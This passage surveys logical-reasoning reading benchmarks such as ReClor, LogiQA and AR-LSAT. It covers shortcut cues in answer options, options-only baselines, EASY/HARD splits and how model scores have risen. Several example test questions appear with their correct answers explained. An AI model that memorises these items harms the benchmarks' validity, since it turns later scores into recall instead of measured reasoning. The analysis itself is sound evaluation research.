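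Liu and colleagues state that most of the facts needed to answer LogiQA questions are in the passage, but they did not label questions to measure this. The claim is clearly true of the football question, where knowing about football does not help. It is less true of ReClor's argument questions, such as the headlights one, which relies on an unstated belief about careful drivers. In this respect, ReClor is closer than LogiQA to COSMOS QA.

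### Short passages and long options

ReClor's passages average 73.6 tokens (words or pieces of words), compared with 321.9 for RACE. ReClor's answer options are longer, averaging 20.6 tokens compared with 5.3 in RACE. In a typical ReClor question, the four options together are slightly longer than the passage, while in RACE they are about a fifteenth of the passage's length.

A RACE question may depend on two or three sentences in a page of text, so much of the reader's work is finding them. ReClor passages are short arguments with little to search through, and Yu and colleagues write that every sentence in them is important. The reader has to compare the argument with four full statements.

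Logical reasoning benchmarks differ from general question-answering tests more in their long options than in their short passages. COSMOS QA's passages are about as short as ReClor's, at 70.3 tokens, but its options average only about eight tokens, compared with 15.8 in LogiQA.

### Who wrote the questions

Crowdworkers wrote the questions for SQuAD, HotpotQA, DROP and COSMOS QA, often quickly. For SQuAD, Rajpurkar and colleagues asked them to spend about four minutes on each paragraph and write up to five questions. Experts wrote the questions for both RACE and the logical benchmarks, but for different purposes. RACE's questions come from English teachers who wanted to know whether students understood the English, while the LSAT and the civil service examination are meant for fluent readers and test how well they reason.

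Two of the crowdsourced tests are hard partly because their makers screened out questions that a program could answer. Dua and colleagues let workers submit only questions that an existing reading program, BiDAF, got wrong. Yang and colleagues ran their own model on the questions that needed both paragraphs and put the 60% it answered confidently into the training set rather than the test.

Questions that a program from 2018 couldn't answer are not necessarily hard for people. Experts scored 96.4% on DROP, by a measure that gives partial credit, and crowdworkers voting in groups of three scored 94% on COSMOS QA. Graduate students averaged 63% on ReClor, a logical reasoning test. People don't always score lower on logical reasoning tests, though. Postgraduates averaged 86% on LogiQA, while crowdworkers scored only 73.3% on RACE, a general test, perhaps because some of them hurried through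 the long passages.

### What makes a distractor wrong

SQuAD, DROP and HotpotQA have no answer options, so a wrong answer is simply some other name, number or phrase. (Yang and colleagues do use the word "distractors", but they mean eight extra paragraphs that they mixed in with the two useful ones.)

One RACE passage is set in England before postage stamps, when the person receiving a letter paid for it. A girl called Alice hands a letter back to the mailman, saying she doesn't have enough money. After a stranger pays, she explains that she had already learned the news from marks on the envelope. The question is why she handed the letter back. One distractor is that she had no money for the postage, which closely matches what she told the mailman. The right option is that she already knew what was in the letter. A reader who stops at the first matching sentence will get this wrong, even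 though the passage gives the real reason later.

LogiQA's question about a dormitory and a workshop has a distractor that the reader can't rule out by reading further. The reader must find the option that links the premise that no textile workers live in area A to the conclusion that some employees in workshop B do not live there. The correct option is that some textile workers work in workshop B. That distractor is that some employees in workshop B are not textile workers.

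Nothing in the passage contradicts this distractor, and it may well be true, but it is the wrong answer because it does not complete the argument. Suppose workshop B employs only ten clerks, all of whom live in area A. Then the premise and the distractor are both true, but the conclusion is false. This can't happen with the right option, because a textile worker in workshop B has to live somewhere other than area A.

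All ten words of that distractor appear in the passage. The right option has seven words, and one of them, "work", appears in the passage only inside longer words such as "working". A program that looked for words from the passage would therefore choose the distractor.

### Programs that only match words

Researchers use two such programs to check how much of a test can be solved without reasoning. The simpler one, word matching, works in three steps.

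1. List the words in the passage and the question.
2. For each option, measure how many of its words are on the list.
3. Choose the option with the greatest overlap.

The sliding window also considers where the words are.

1. Join the question and one option into a single string of words.
2. Compare that string with a short stretch of the passage, called the window, and add up the matches, giving rare words more weight than common ones.
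3. Repeat this for every window in the passage and keep the highest score.
4. Do the same for the other options and choose the one that scores best.

This works well when one sentence in the passage contains the answer, because that sentence will probably share words with both the question and the right option. The dormitory question provides fewer such clues, because it asks only for "the missing premise of the above argument" and does not point to any part of the passage.

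The sliding window's scores on four tests, each with four options per question, differ widely, both before and after the correction for guessing.

| Test | Sliding window score | Corrected for guessing |
|---|---|---|
| MCTest | 51.5% | 35% |
| RACE | 32.2% | 10% |
| COSMOS QA | 24.9% | 0% |
| LogiQA | 22.51% | below 0% |

Liu and colleagues note that the LogiQA score is lower than random guessing would give. The difference is probably due to chance, because a guesser will usually score between 22% and 28% on 867 questions. The simpler word-matching program scored 28.37%, just outside that range, so the right option may share slightly more words with the passage than the wrong options do. On the Chinese version, however, word matching scored 25.74%, about what guessing would give.

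The large gap is between MCTest and the other three. The sliding window is already little help on RACE, a general test, and no help on COSMOS QA. Huang and colleagues designed COSMOS QA this way by advising workers to put as many words from the passage as possible into the wrong options and fewer into the right one. A low score for these programs shows that one shortcut doesn't work, but it isn't evidence that the questions require logic, and other shortcuts may still work.

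### Whether encoders prefer familiar words

A trained model might favour options that repeat the passage even when doing so doesn't help it answer correctly. To check this, Liu and colleagues marked the option in each LogiQA question that shared the most words with the passage, then counted how often each model chose it.

| Model | Chose the best-matching option |
|---|---|
| Co-matching network | 40.74% |
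| Gated-attention reader | 37.33% |
| Stanford attentive reader | 35.47% |
| BERT | 34.23% |
| RoBERTa | 32.08% |

The best-matching option is right 28.37% of the time, so a perfect model would choose it that often. A random guesser would choose it 25% of the time. All five models chose it more often than either would. The three with the strongest preference for it are older neural networks that compare the text with each option and lack the large-scale pre-training of BERT and RoBERTa.

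RoBERTa's preference is slight, at seven points above the guesser's rate but less than four above the perfect model's, with a margin of error of about three points. Word overlap with the passage therefore explains only a few of RoBERTa's mistakes, and something else must account for most of the gap between its 35.31% and the students' 86%. The count also measures only overlap with the passage, so it would miss any patterns within the options that RoBERTa could have relied on.

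### Training on a general test first

If a general test and a logical one require the same skills, training on the first should help with the second. Researchers have fine-tuned encoders on RACE, a general test with nearly 88,000 training questions, then on a second test, and compared the results with training on the second test alone.

| Second test | Encoder | Without RACE | With RACE first |
|---|---|---|---|
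| ReClor | RoBERTa-large | 55.6% | 65.1% |
| ReClor | RoBERTa-base | 48.5% | 53.0% |
| LogiQA | RoBERTa-base | 35.31% | 35.07% |
| COSMOS QA | BERT-large | 67.1% | 68.2% |

RACE seems to help a great deal with ReClor and not at all with LogiQA, partly because the two teams used different models. RoBERTa-large gained 9.5 points on ReClor, while Liu and colleagues used the smaller RoBERTa-base on LogiQA. RoBERTa-base gained only 4.5 points on ReClor. Each test has 1,000 questions or fewer, so such a change could be off by about four points in either direction, and the two RoBERTa-base results may not conflict.

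The question types probably matter too. Yu and colleagues found that training on RACE raised the ReClor accuracy of another encoder, XLNet-large, from 56.0% to 62.4%. Among the harder questions, it improved markedly on those that ask for the main point or for the statement the passage most strongly supports. RACE has similar questions, such as choosing the best title for a passage, whereas LogiQA concentrates on conditions and categories. But main-point and most-strongly-supported questions make up only 9.2% of ReClor's test, so accuracy on them would have had to rise by about 70 percentage points to produce the whole gain. Training on RACE must also have helped more generally, perhaps with reading difficult English or comparing four options.

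Liu and colleagues also tested RoBERTa on LogiQA after training it only on other datasets. It scored 26.86% after training on RACE and 28.73% after training on COSMOS QA, both close to chance. By contrast, BERT-large trained only on RACE scored 42.5% on COSMOS QA, well above chance. Training on COSMOS QA and then on LogiQA gave 35.11% on LogiQA, no better than training on LogiQA alone. These results fit their view that LogiQA requires something that neither ordinary reading practice nor common sense provides.

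The LogiQA result is weak evidence, though, because RoBERTa did poorly on LogiQA even after training on it. A model that has learned so little about a test may not benefit from extra training that would help a better model. The ReClor result is more informative. The 9.5-point gain is too large to be chance, and it came from training on a school English exam, so a higher ReClor score can reflect better general reading as well as better logic.

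### Where the general tests stand now

These tests are now largely too easy for language models. In 2019, Dua and colleagues already described SQuAD as a test on which systems had reached human performance. DROP remained useful for longer, and developers of large language models used it for several years.

*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (Deveci and Ataman, 2025) lists the 52 benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google used to report on their main models up to August 2025. Three are classed as reading comprehension and question answering: DROP, a set of school science questions, and a set of factual questions that models answer from memory. Only DROP includes a passage to read. SQuAD, RACE, HotpotQA and COSMOS QA are not on the list.

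Deveci and Ataman treat a benchmark as saturated once a model scores at least 80% on it. By that standard, DROP was saturated by 2025, since the only unsaturated benchmarks from before 2023 were two video tests. They also found that developers tend to stop reporting a benchmark after their models do well on it, because it no longer separates models. Most of the newer benchmarks on the list cover other areas, such as mathematics, programming, images and software tool use. Deveci and Ataman suggest that commercial uses may have influenced what they cover.

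Academic researchers still use the older tests to compare methods. *KGCaRe* (2026), which answers questions using a graph of facts built from text, reports results on 500 questions from HotpotQA. A sample of that size is enough to show whether a method helps, even if the questions would be easy for the strongest models.

The three developers stopped reporting results on DROP, but Deveci and Ataman list ReClor and LogiQA among the benchmarks that none of them had used in the first place. Scores for those companies' models on ReClor and LogiQA therefore come mostly from outside researchers, who choose their own prompts and settings.

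## Experiments that hide part of the question

A model that answers by deduction should do no better than chance when it cannot see the passage. In an options-only test, researchers show a model only the answer options, without the passage or the question. If the model scores well above chance, the options themselves contain information about which one is right.

### Labelling half of a pair

The idea comes from natural language inference, in which a model labels how a hypothesis relates to a premise. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. On the collection by Bowman and colleagues, it chose the correct label 67% of the time, while always choosing the most common label would have scored 34%.

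The classifier could do this because crowdworkers wrote each type of sentence in predictable ways. To contradict a caption, they often used a word such as "nobody" or "no". To write a neutral sentence, they often added a cause or a purpose, which made neutral sentences longer. For an entailment, they replaced a specific word with a general one, such as "dog" with "animal". The instructions may have encouraged this, since their sample entailment was "There are animals outdoors", and both "animal" and "outdoors" were strong signs of entailment.

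In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) tested a model that saw only the second sentence of each pair, the hypothesis. On six of ten datasets, it did better than always guessing the most common label. The relative gains were largest on the two datasets for which people had written a sentence to fit each label. Examiners similarly write one right option and several wrong ones, so their options could also contain cues to the answer.

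### From hypotheses to arguments

Niven and Kao (2019), in *Probing Neural Network Comprehension of Natural Language Arguments*, studied a task closer to ReClor's argument questions. Each item has a claim, a reason and two statements, and the model picks the statement that connects the reason to the claim. In one item, the claim is that Google is not a harmful monopoly, and the reason is that people can choose not to use it. The right statement is that other search engines do not redirect to Google, and the wrong one is that they all do.

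BERT's best run scored 77%, three points below the average for untrained people. When Niven and Kao trained it on the two statements alone, without the rest of the question, its best run still scored 71%. One cue to the right answer was the word "not". When only one statement contained it, that statement was right 61% of the time.

This showed only that BERT could have relied on cues. To test whether it did, Niven and Kao added a mirrored copy of every item, in which they negated the claim and swapped the right and wrong statements. If the claim is that Google *is* a harmful monopoly, the statement that all other search engines redirect to it becomes the right one. Each word then appears in right statements exactly as often as in wrong ones. BERT's best score on the mirrored test was 53%, against 50% for guessing. This is much stronger evidence that BERT relied on cues than the 71% is, because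 the mirroring removed the cues and left the task unchanged.

### How ReClor's makers looked for shortcuts

Yu and colleagues used an options-only test to divide ReClor's 1,000 test questions into two sets, EASY and HARD.

1. They took five models: GPT, GPT-2, and the smaller versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa. They trained each one on the training questions with only the options visible.
2. They did this four times per model, each time with a different random seed, a number that determines the random choices made during training.
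3. For each model, they listed the test questions that it answered correctly in all four runs.
4. They put a question in EASY if it was on at least one of the five lists, and in HARD otherwise.

The four runs are meant to exclude lucky guesses. A model that guesses at random has a 0.25⁴, or 0.39%, chance of getting a question right four times in a row, or about 4 questions in 1,000. Five such models would put at most about 20 questions in EASY, but Yu and colleagues found 440.

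The lists contained between 200 and 245 questions each and overlapped a great deal. Unrelated lists of those sizes would together have covered about 730 questions. The five models therefore mostly succeeded on the same questions, presumably because of the same cues.

The figure of 20 is too low, though, because it treats the four runs as independent guesses. All four used the same training questions, so a model may well make the same choice each time. A model that always picked the longest option would be right in all four runs on about 250 questions, even if length had nothing to do with the answer. Some of the 440 questions in EASY are probably there for a similar reason.

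Average accuracy is better evidence that the cues are real. When shown only the answer options, the five models averaged between 41.7% and 43.2%, while a guesser would usually score between 22% and 28%. Corrected so that guessing averages 0%, the models' scores are between 22% and 24%.

### Scores on EASY and HARD

Yu and colleagues then compared the scores of several models, and of ten graduate students, on the two sets.

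| Test-taker | What it saw | EASY | HARD | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT | Everything | 73.0% | 23.8% | 45.4% |
| XLNet-large | Everything | 75.7% | 40.5% | 56.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | Options only | 69.5% | 22.5% | 43.2% |
| RoBERTa-large | Question and options | 72.0% | 25.2% | 45.8% |
| RoBERTa-large | Everything | 75.5% | 40.0% | 55.6% |
| RoBERTa-large, trained on RACE first | Everything | 78.9% | 54.3% | 65.1% |
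| Graduate students | Everything | 57.1% | 67.2% | 63.0% |

The overall score is the average of the scores on the two sets, weighted by their size. For RoBERTa-large with everything visible, it is (0.44 × 75.5) + (0.56 × 40.0) = 33.2 + 22.4 = 55.6. EASY questions are 44% of the test but account for about 60% of RoBERTa-large's correct answers.

Yu and colleagues conclude that the models are good at exploiting biases but far from real logical reasoning, with HARD scores close to or slightly better than random guessing. This describes GPT fairly, since its 23.8% on HARD is no better than chance. Its overall score of 45.4% is only three points above its average when given only the options, so it seems to have made little use of the passage.

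RoBERTa-large scored 40.0% on the 560 HARD questions, well above the 21% to 29% that a guesser would usually score. Adding the passage to the question and options raised its score by about 15 points on HARD but by only 3.5 on EASY. RoBERTa-large evidently used the passage, mostly on questions where the options were of little help.

The correct answers may not have come from logical reasoning. On HARD, the larger versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa did poorly on questions about strengthening or weakening an argument, but better on questions about finding the main point, which is closer to ordinary reading.

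### Words and lengths that predict the right option

To find out what the cues were, Yu and colleagues borrowed a measure from Poliak and colleagues. For each token, they counted how many options in the training set contained it and what share of those options were right:

p(right | token) = count(token, right) / count(token)

If a token carries no information about the answer, about 25% of its appearances should be in right options. Among tokens that appeared at least 20 times, "motive" had the highest share, at 65.2% (15 of 23). "Thereby" was in the right option in 14 of 25 appearances, and "consequence" in 11 of 21. Right options were also slightly longer, averaging 23.06 tokens compared with 21.82 for wrong ones.

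These cues can't explain much. The training set has 18,552 options, so a word that appears in 23 of them will rarely help. Some words will also score highly by luck in a vocabulary as large as ReClor's. A length difference of about one token in 22 is a weak guide to the answer to any particular question.

The models must therefore have relied mostly on subtler cues, such as combinations of words or how the options compare with each other. One such cue may be how strongly an option is worded. In ReClor's question about the whole-language method, one distractor is that the method "invariably" succeeds in teaching awareness of sounds. The right option is only that the method does not prevent some children from learning what letters stand for. When the task is to find what follows from a passage, a weak claim is easier to support than a strong one, so a candidate who has to guess has a better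 chance if they avoid options with words like "invariably". It is not known whether the models learned this.

### How much of the gap comes from the sorting

HARD consists of the questions that five models did not consistently answer correctly when given only the options. Similar models will tend to do badly on those questions whether or not the options contain cues.

Suppose the questions contained no cues, and each of the five models chose answers by its own fixed rule, unrelated to which answer was correct. Each model would be right on 25% of the questions. The EASY set would contain every question that at least one model got right, which is 1 − 0.75⁵, or 76%, of them. Each model would then score 33% on EASY and 0% on HARD, a 33-point gap caused entirely by the sorting.

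The real effect is smaller, because the models' choices varied between runs, but there are signs of it. The sorting did not use the larger versions of BERT, XLNet and RoBERTa. Given only the options, these scored 21.3%, 24.6% and 22.5% on HARD, all slightly below chance. They probably shared some preferences with their smaller versions, and the sorting had removed many of the questions on which those preferences led to the right answer. To the extent that an encoder still relies on these preferences when given the passage, its HARD score will understate its reasoning ability. The same problem affects any set of questions chosen because models failed them.

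HARD questions may also contain shortcuts of their own. For example, Gururangan and colleagues, who introduced this kind of split for natural language inference, noted that removing all the contradictions that contain "no" creates a new cue, because the remaining sentences with "no" are mostly neutral or entailments.

A shortcut can also depend on two parts of a question together, and a test that hides one part won't detect it. In *Misleading Failures of Partial-input Baselines*, Feng, Wallace and Boyd-Graber (2019) trained BERT on hypotheses alone and got 70.1% accuracy. When they added one word, the last noun of the premise, accuracy rose to 74.6%, so the model solved about 15% of the items it had previously failed. In one of these items, the hypothesis is that a young boy is crying and the added word is "camera". That word doesn't tell a reader whether the boy is crying, but children in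 captions that mention cameras are often smiling, so the model could learn to label such pairs as contradictions.

RoBERTa-large's 15-point gain on HARD could partly come from patterns like this, which link a word in the passage to a word in an option. So HARD scores can be too low because of the sorting, or too high because of shortcuts the sorting missed.

### The students' scores

The students did better on HARD than on EASY, unlike the models. They answered only 100 questions between them, and their percentages are consistent with 24 correct answers out of 42 on EASY and 39 out of 58 on HARD. The ten-point difference has a margin of error of about 19 points either way. Yu and colleagues attribute the difference to the small number of students and say that people perform relatively consistently on the two sets.

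The students did not share the models' pattern. RoBERTa-large scored 35 points higher on EASY than on HARD, while the students' advantage on EASY was at most about nine points, allowing for the margin of error. The sample is too small to show that the two sets are equally difficult for people, or that HARD is easier. Whatever made the EASY questions easy for the encoders did not help the students nearly as much, perhaps because the students read the passage and had not studied thousands of earlier answer options.

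### LogiQA without its passages

Liu and colleagues ran a similar experiment on LogiQA but did not divide the questions into sets. RoBERTa's accuracy fell from 35.31% to 28.92% when they removed the passage. Removing the question instead made less difference, probably because many questions have similar wording. They conclude that any bias in LogiQA is weak.

The other explanation is that RoBERTa's score had little room to fall. With everything visible, it was only 10 points above chance, so hiding the passage could not have lowered it by much more than that. Liu and colleagues compare the fall of about six points with a drop from 67.1% to 55.9% on COSMOS QA, but in that case the model was 42 points above chance before the passage was removed and 31 points above it afterwards.

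A low score without the passage can mean that there are no cues, or that the model failed to find them. For RoBERTa, the second explanation is at least as plausible as the first. Its score of 28.92% is also just above the range expected from random guessing, which suggests there were some cues.

Later results from stronger models support this. In *JustLogic*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) removed the premises from questions in LogiQA 2.0 and left the rest. Language models still answered 52.1% of the questions correctly, or 36% after correcting for guessing. On FOLIO, which has three possible answers, accuracy without the premises was 40.0%, much closer to the chance rate of 33.3%.

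Chen and colleagues attribute these scores to prior knowledge, and some LogiQA questions can be answered that way. In one, David supervises Jack, Jack supervises Mark, and David has a higher salary than Jack. The right option is that one employee supervises another who earns less than he does, and another option is that one employee supervises another who earns more. Anyone who knows that supervisors usually earn more than the people they supervise could choose correctly without reading about David, but nobody could answer the football question that way.

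Besides drawing on prior knowledge, the models could have picked up cues in the options or remembered the questions from their training data. The 52.1% result does not distinguish between these explanations. Whatever the cause, LogiQA 2.0's questions do not all seem to require the passage.

*DivLogicEval* reports a related experiment in which GPT-3.5 saw the whole question but was told to answer as well as it could without logical reasoning. Its accuracy rose from 57.3% to 59.8% on ReClor and from 51.9% to 53.2% on LogiQA 2.0, but fell from 32.2% to 28.6% on the researchers' own counterintuitive questions. They infer that the two older benchmarks depend less on logic. This evidence is weak, because the model may have reasoned despite the instruction, and the two rises are small enough to be chance.

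### Language models that see only the options

Prompted language models can score above chance from the answer options alone, even though they see a few examples at most, while encoders learn cues from thousands of training questions. In *Artifacts or Abduction*, Balepur, Ravichander and Rudinger (2024) gave four models only the options from three benchmarks: ARC (school science), MMLU (mostly college subjects) and HellaSwag (common sense). In 11 of the 12 pairings of model and benchmark, the model did significantly better than it would have by always choosing the most common letter. The highest score was 58.5%, by Llama 2 on HellaSwag.

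Balepur and colleagues tested three explanations.

- **Memory.** They showed the models the question with four blank options, or with the right answer repeated four times. Only a model that remembered the correct letter could do well, and none did.
- **Individual options.** They asked about each option separately. On ARC and MMLU, the models did worse this way than when they saw all four, so part of their success came from comparing the options.
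- **Inferring the question.** They had the models write a question to fit the options and then answer it. This worked about as well as choosing directly. They looked closely at 43 ARC items on which Llama 2 wrote an answerable question and chose the right option. In 42% of them, its question meant the same as the original.

They conclude that models can sometimes work out the missing question, but that this doesn't explain all of their success.

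Reasoning models can also answer many questions from the options alone. In *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025) tested 12 models this way on ARC, MMLU and SuperGPQA, a graduate-level test. All of them scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC. Writing out steps before answering significantly raised accuracy in 15 of 36 combinations of model and benchmark when the models saw only the options, compared with 25 when they also saw the question.

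Balepur and colleagues also sorted 180 of the models' written answers by strategy. Some relied on superficial cues, such as 1.5 being the "messiest" number. More often, the models recalled relevant facts, eliminated false statements, looked for patterns in the options or tried to infer the question. On ARC, the questions that models inferred matched the originals 83% of the time when the model chose the right option, compared with 9% when it chose a wrong one.

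Balepur and colleagues acknowledge that the steps a model writes out may not reflect how it chose its answer, and they treat them as "soft evidence". As a check, they added oddities to the options, such as a duplicate of the right answer, and the models always either mentioned the oddity or changed their answer.

### Shortcut or legitimate inference

These results have led to a dispute about what it means when a model succeeds without seeing the question. The traditional view is that this shows a flaw in the benchmark or the model. Balepur and colleagues reply that whether it does depends on how the model succeeded.

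*BenchMarker* (2026) illustrates the difference with four options: Styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. A model might take a shortcut and choose the soda can because it is the only drink. Or it might infer that the question is about recycling because the other three do not break down, and answer that. It has then more or less answered the original question. To tell the two apart, the researchers have models choose an option and then guess the question. A model that chooses correctly but guesses the wrong question probably used a shortcut.

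Researchers can also remove the cue they suspect a model is using. In one ARC question, the task is to choose the best demonstration of an exothermic reaction, one that gives off heat, from a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle. Given the options without the question, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose the engine because it was the only thing not found in a kitchen. When Balepur and colleagues replaced the engine with a gas stove, the model wrongly chose the glass bottle.

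The argument that a model may be inferring the missing text from the options is persuasive for tests like ARC, where the missing part is a short question and the model is supposed to supply the scientific knowledge itself. It is much less persuasive for logical reading benchmarks, where the main missing part is the passage. A model might guess from the four options about headlights that the question asks for an explanation, but it would still have to guess what needed explaining.

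ReClor's results suggest that knowing the question helps little. RoBERTa-large's accuracy rose by only 2.6 points when Yu and colleagues gave it the question and the options rather than the options alone. Many of ReClor's questions use stock phrases, such as "which one of the following is an assumption required by the argument?", which describe the task but give no information about the argument.

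The type of question also affects how to interpret a right answer given without the passage. On a deductive question, such an answer can't be evidence of deduction. Argument questions are less clear-cut, because a model that uses common sense to choose between options is using part of what the examiners wanted to test.

### What a model can do and what it does

A model that can exploit the options may not do so when it sees the whole question. *Measuring and Improving Attentiveness to Partial Inputs with Counterfactuals* (2023) credits Srikanth and Rudinger with making this point about natural language inference. They proposed testing it with counterfactuals, which are versions of an item altered to show whether a model ignores part of it. For the football question, one could change the coach's rules so that a different option is right and see whether the model changes its answer.

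Balepur and Rudinger (2024), in *Is Your Large Language Model Knowledgeable or a Choices-Only Cheater?*, applied a similar idea to language models. From six common-sense datasets on which options-only accuracy was high, they extracted 820 questions to expose models that depended too much on the options. The 12 models they tested did not show this dependence when they could also see the question. This result differs sharply from BERT's complete failure on Niven and Kao's mirrored test. One likely reason is that BERT had learned the task from 1,210 examples full of cues, while language models learn from far more varied text.

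A high-scoring model's own options-only score puts an upper limit on how much of its full score could come from the options alone. If a model scores 90% on ReClor with the passage, question and options, and 60% with only the options, then it needed the passage or the question to answer at least 30% of the questions correctly. The encoders' 43% can't replace the model's own figure, because a stronger model may find more clues in the options. Needing the passage also doesn't prove that a model reasoned from it, since the passage may only have helped it recognise a question from its training data.

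## Rising scores and examinations the models had not seen

In 2020, RoBERTa-large answered 55.6% of ReClor's test questions correctly. In *KDASO*, Cheng, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported 96.6% for Google's Gemini 3 Pro. Scores on LogiQA and AR-LSAT have risen even more.

| Year | Model | ReClor | LogiQA | AR-LSAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020–21 | RoBERTa | 55.6% | 36.6% | 23.1% |
| 2021 | LReasoner, built on RoBERTa | 62.4% | 40.6% | – |
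| 2023 | IDOL, built on RoBERTa | 63.9% | 41.8% | – |
| 2023 | GPT-4 | 87.2% | 72.3% | 33.5% |
| 2025 | QwQ-32B | 93.8% | 85.7% | 92.4% |
| 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 96.6% | – | 94.2% |

The rows are only roughly comparable. GPT-4 and QwQ-32B answered ReClor's 500 validation questions because the test answers are secret. Their LogiQA scores are for LogiQA 2.0, which seems to be easier for models, since RoBERTa-base scored 35% on the first version and 49% on the second. Even so, the rise on every benchmark is far too large to be explained by differences in the questions. It could come from better deduction, better reading or memorised answers.

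### Adding logic to an encoder

Researchers first tried to raise scores by building logic into the training of encoders. In *Logic-Driven Context Extension and Data Augmentation for Logical Reasoning of Text*, Wang, Zhong and colleagues (2021) describe LReasoner, which combines an encoder with a small program that handles conditionals. In their example from ReClor, the reader must choose what has to be true given two statements: if you have no keyboarding skills, you will not be able to use a computer, and if you can't use a computer, you will not be able to write your essays with a word processing program.

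1. A parser, which is a program that analyses grammar, picks out the phrases to reason about. Here they are having keyboarding skills (K), using a computer (C) and writing essays with a word processor (E).
2. The program looks for negative words, such as "not" and "unable", and for signs of a condition, such as "if" and "unless". It records the passage as "not K → not C" and "not C → not E", where the arrow means "if … then".
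3. It adds the contrapositive of each conditional, which swaps the two halves and negates both. This gives "C → K" and "E → C".
4. It chains together conditionals that share a term. This gives "not K → not E" and "E → K".
5. For each option, it selects up to two of these new conditionals that mention the same things, puts them into English with a template, and adds them to the text.
6. The encoder reads the longer text and scores the options as usual.

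The correct option is that anyone who can write essays with a word processor has at least some keyboarding skills, or "E → K". The program derives this before the encoder processes any text, so the encoder only has to detect that two sentences match. A higher score for LReasoner is therefore poor evidence that the encoder can perform deduction.

(The distractors all run a conditional backwards. Two of them, "K → E" and "not E → not K", even make the same claim in different words. Only one option can be right, so a test-taker who noticed this could reject both without reading the passage.)

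The other half of LReasoner changes how the encoder learns. The program takes a training passage, picks one of its conditionals at random, and deletes it, reverses it or negates one of its halves. The encoder then has to give the right option a higher score with the original passage than with the altered one. If *s* is the score with the original passage and *t* the score with the altered one, training adds this penalty:

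penalty = −log( e^s / (e^s + e^t) )

The penalty is 0.69 when the two scores are equal and approaches zero as *s* rises further above *t*. This part does target the encoder's own abilities, because the two passages share nearly all their words but differ in their logic.

With both parts, RoBERTa-large rose from 55.6% to 62.4% on ReClor, and a later encoder, ALBERT, rose from 66.5% to 70.7%.

### How much of the gain came from logic

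With logically altered passages alone, and no added conditionals, RoBERTa scored 61.0%, a gain of 5.4 points. When Wang and colleagues instead deleted a random sentence, without regard to logic, it scored 58.9%. Most of the gain therefore came from comparing a good passage with any damaged one, and the logical edits added only 2.1 points.

*IDOL* shows much the same pattern. Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) collected millions of Wikipedia paragraphs containing words such as "because", "therefore", "not" and "although", and hid most of those words. They then trained encoders to identify whether each missing word marked a premise, a conclusion, a negation, a contrast or an addition, or had no logical role. They also trained the encoders to fill in ordinary missing words, as in normal pre-training.

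IDOL raised RoBERTa's score to 63.9% on ReClor and from 36.6% to 41.8% on LogiQA. It also raised the ReClor score of DeBERTa, a stronger encoder, from 75.3% to 80.6%. But when Xu and colleagues averaged four training runs, RoBERTa's gain on ReClor was smaller, from 55.2% to 60.6%. Training RoBERTa only to fill in ordinary missing words in the same paragraphs raised its score to 58.4%, so training it to name the logical words added 2.2 points.

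They also removed all the logical words from ReClor's training questions. RoBERTa's accuracy on the validation questions fell by only 3.6 points, from 62.7% to 59.1%, which suggests that it had learned little from those words.

Other teams turned the passage into a graph. *Fact-driven Logical Reasoning* (Ouyang, Zhang and Zhao, 2021) describes Focal Reasoner, which breaks each sentence into facts with a subject, a verb and an object, and links facts that refer to the same thing. A second neural network passes information along the links.

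A better encoder helped more than any of these methods. Without any added logic, ALBERT scored 11 points higher on ReClor than RoBERTa, and DeBERTa scored 20 points higher. Encoders improved on ReClor mainly because they became better at processing language in general.

Progress on deduction was slower. ALBERT scored lowest of the 17 question types on implication, the plainly deductive one, at 43.8%. LReasoner raised this to 54.3%, about five more correct answers out of 46, but implication was still its weakest type.

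### GPT-4 and the logic games

In February 2023, Xu and colleagues compared IDOL with ChatGPT on 30 ReClor questions. IDOL scored 80% and ChatGPT scored 70%. The difference is three questions, but it suggests that a specially trained encoder could still compete with a prompted language model.

GPT-4 appeared the following month. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the Logical Reasoning Ability of ChatGPT and GPT-4*, tested both models without training them on the benchmarks. ChatGPT scored 57.4% on ReClor and 52.4% on LogiQA 2.0, about the same as a fine-tuned RoBERTa-base. GPT-4 scored 87.2% and 72.3%.

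On AR-LSAT, though, ChatGPT scored 20.4%, about what guessing would give, and GPT-4 scored only 33.5%. Liu and colleagues treat AR-LSAT as unfamiliar material because the dataset was new, but its questions come from LSATs given between 1991 and 2016. Many of ReClor's questions also come from published LSATs. If GPT-4 had reached 87% on ReClor mainly through memorized answers, we would expect it to have memorized many of the AR-LSAT answers too.

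A likelier explanation is that logic games take more steps. *Draft-and-Prune* (2026) defines an option as one that must be true if the passage entails it, and one that could be true if it is consistent with the passage. A solver can show that an option could be true by finding one arrangement that includes it and obeys every rule, but to show that it must be true, the solver has to rule out every arrangement in which it is false. Seven directors can be split between two committees in 2⁷, or 128, ways. The rules eliminate most of these quickly, but a model that answers in a few sentences has little room to work through the rest.

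GPT-4 also made plain mistakes on shorter questions. Liu and colleagues examined its first ten errors on LogiQA and attributed four to faulty logic, such as begging the question, three to attaching a statement to the wrong subject, and three to ambiguous wording. In one question, GPT-4 had to challenge the claim that humans originated in Africa. Older fossils from another continent would do so, but GPT-4 compared the fossils' dates and ignored where they came from.

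### Reasoning models

Reasoning models solved most of the logic games. Liu, Teng and colleagues (2023) collected 12 logical reasoning datasets in *GLoRE* and have continued to add results for new models. QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, scored 93.76% on ReClor, 92.35% on AR-LSAT and 85.70% on LogiQA 2.0. Its LogiQA 2.0 score is close to the 86% that three postgraduates averaged on the original LogiQA.

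Cheng and colleagues' results show the change most clearly. GPT-4o, which is not a reasoning model, scored 90.0% on ReClor and 28.3% on AR-LSAT. DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model, scored 96.0% and 95.2%. They differ by 6 points on ReClor and 67 points on AR-LSAT's logic games. The best reasoning models are no longer far from perfect on AR-LSAT, although *Draft-and-Prune* described existing methods that way as late as March 2026.

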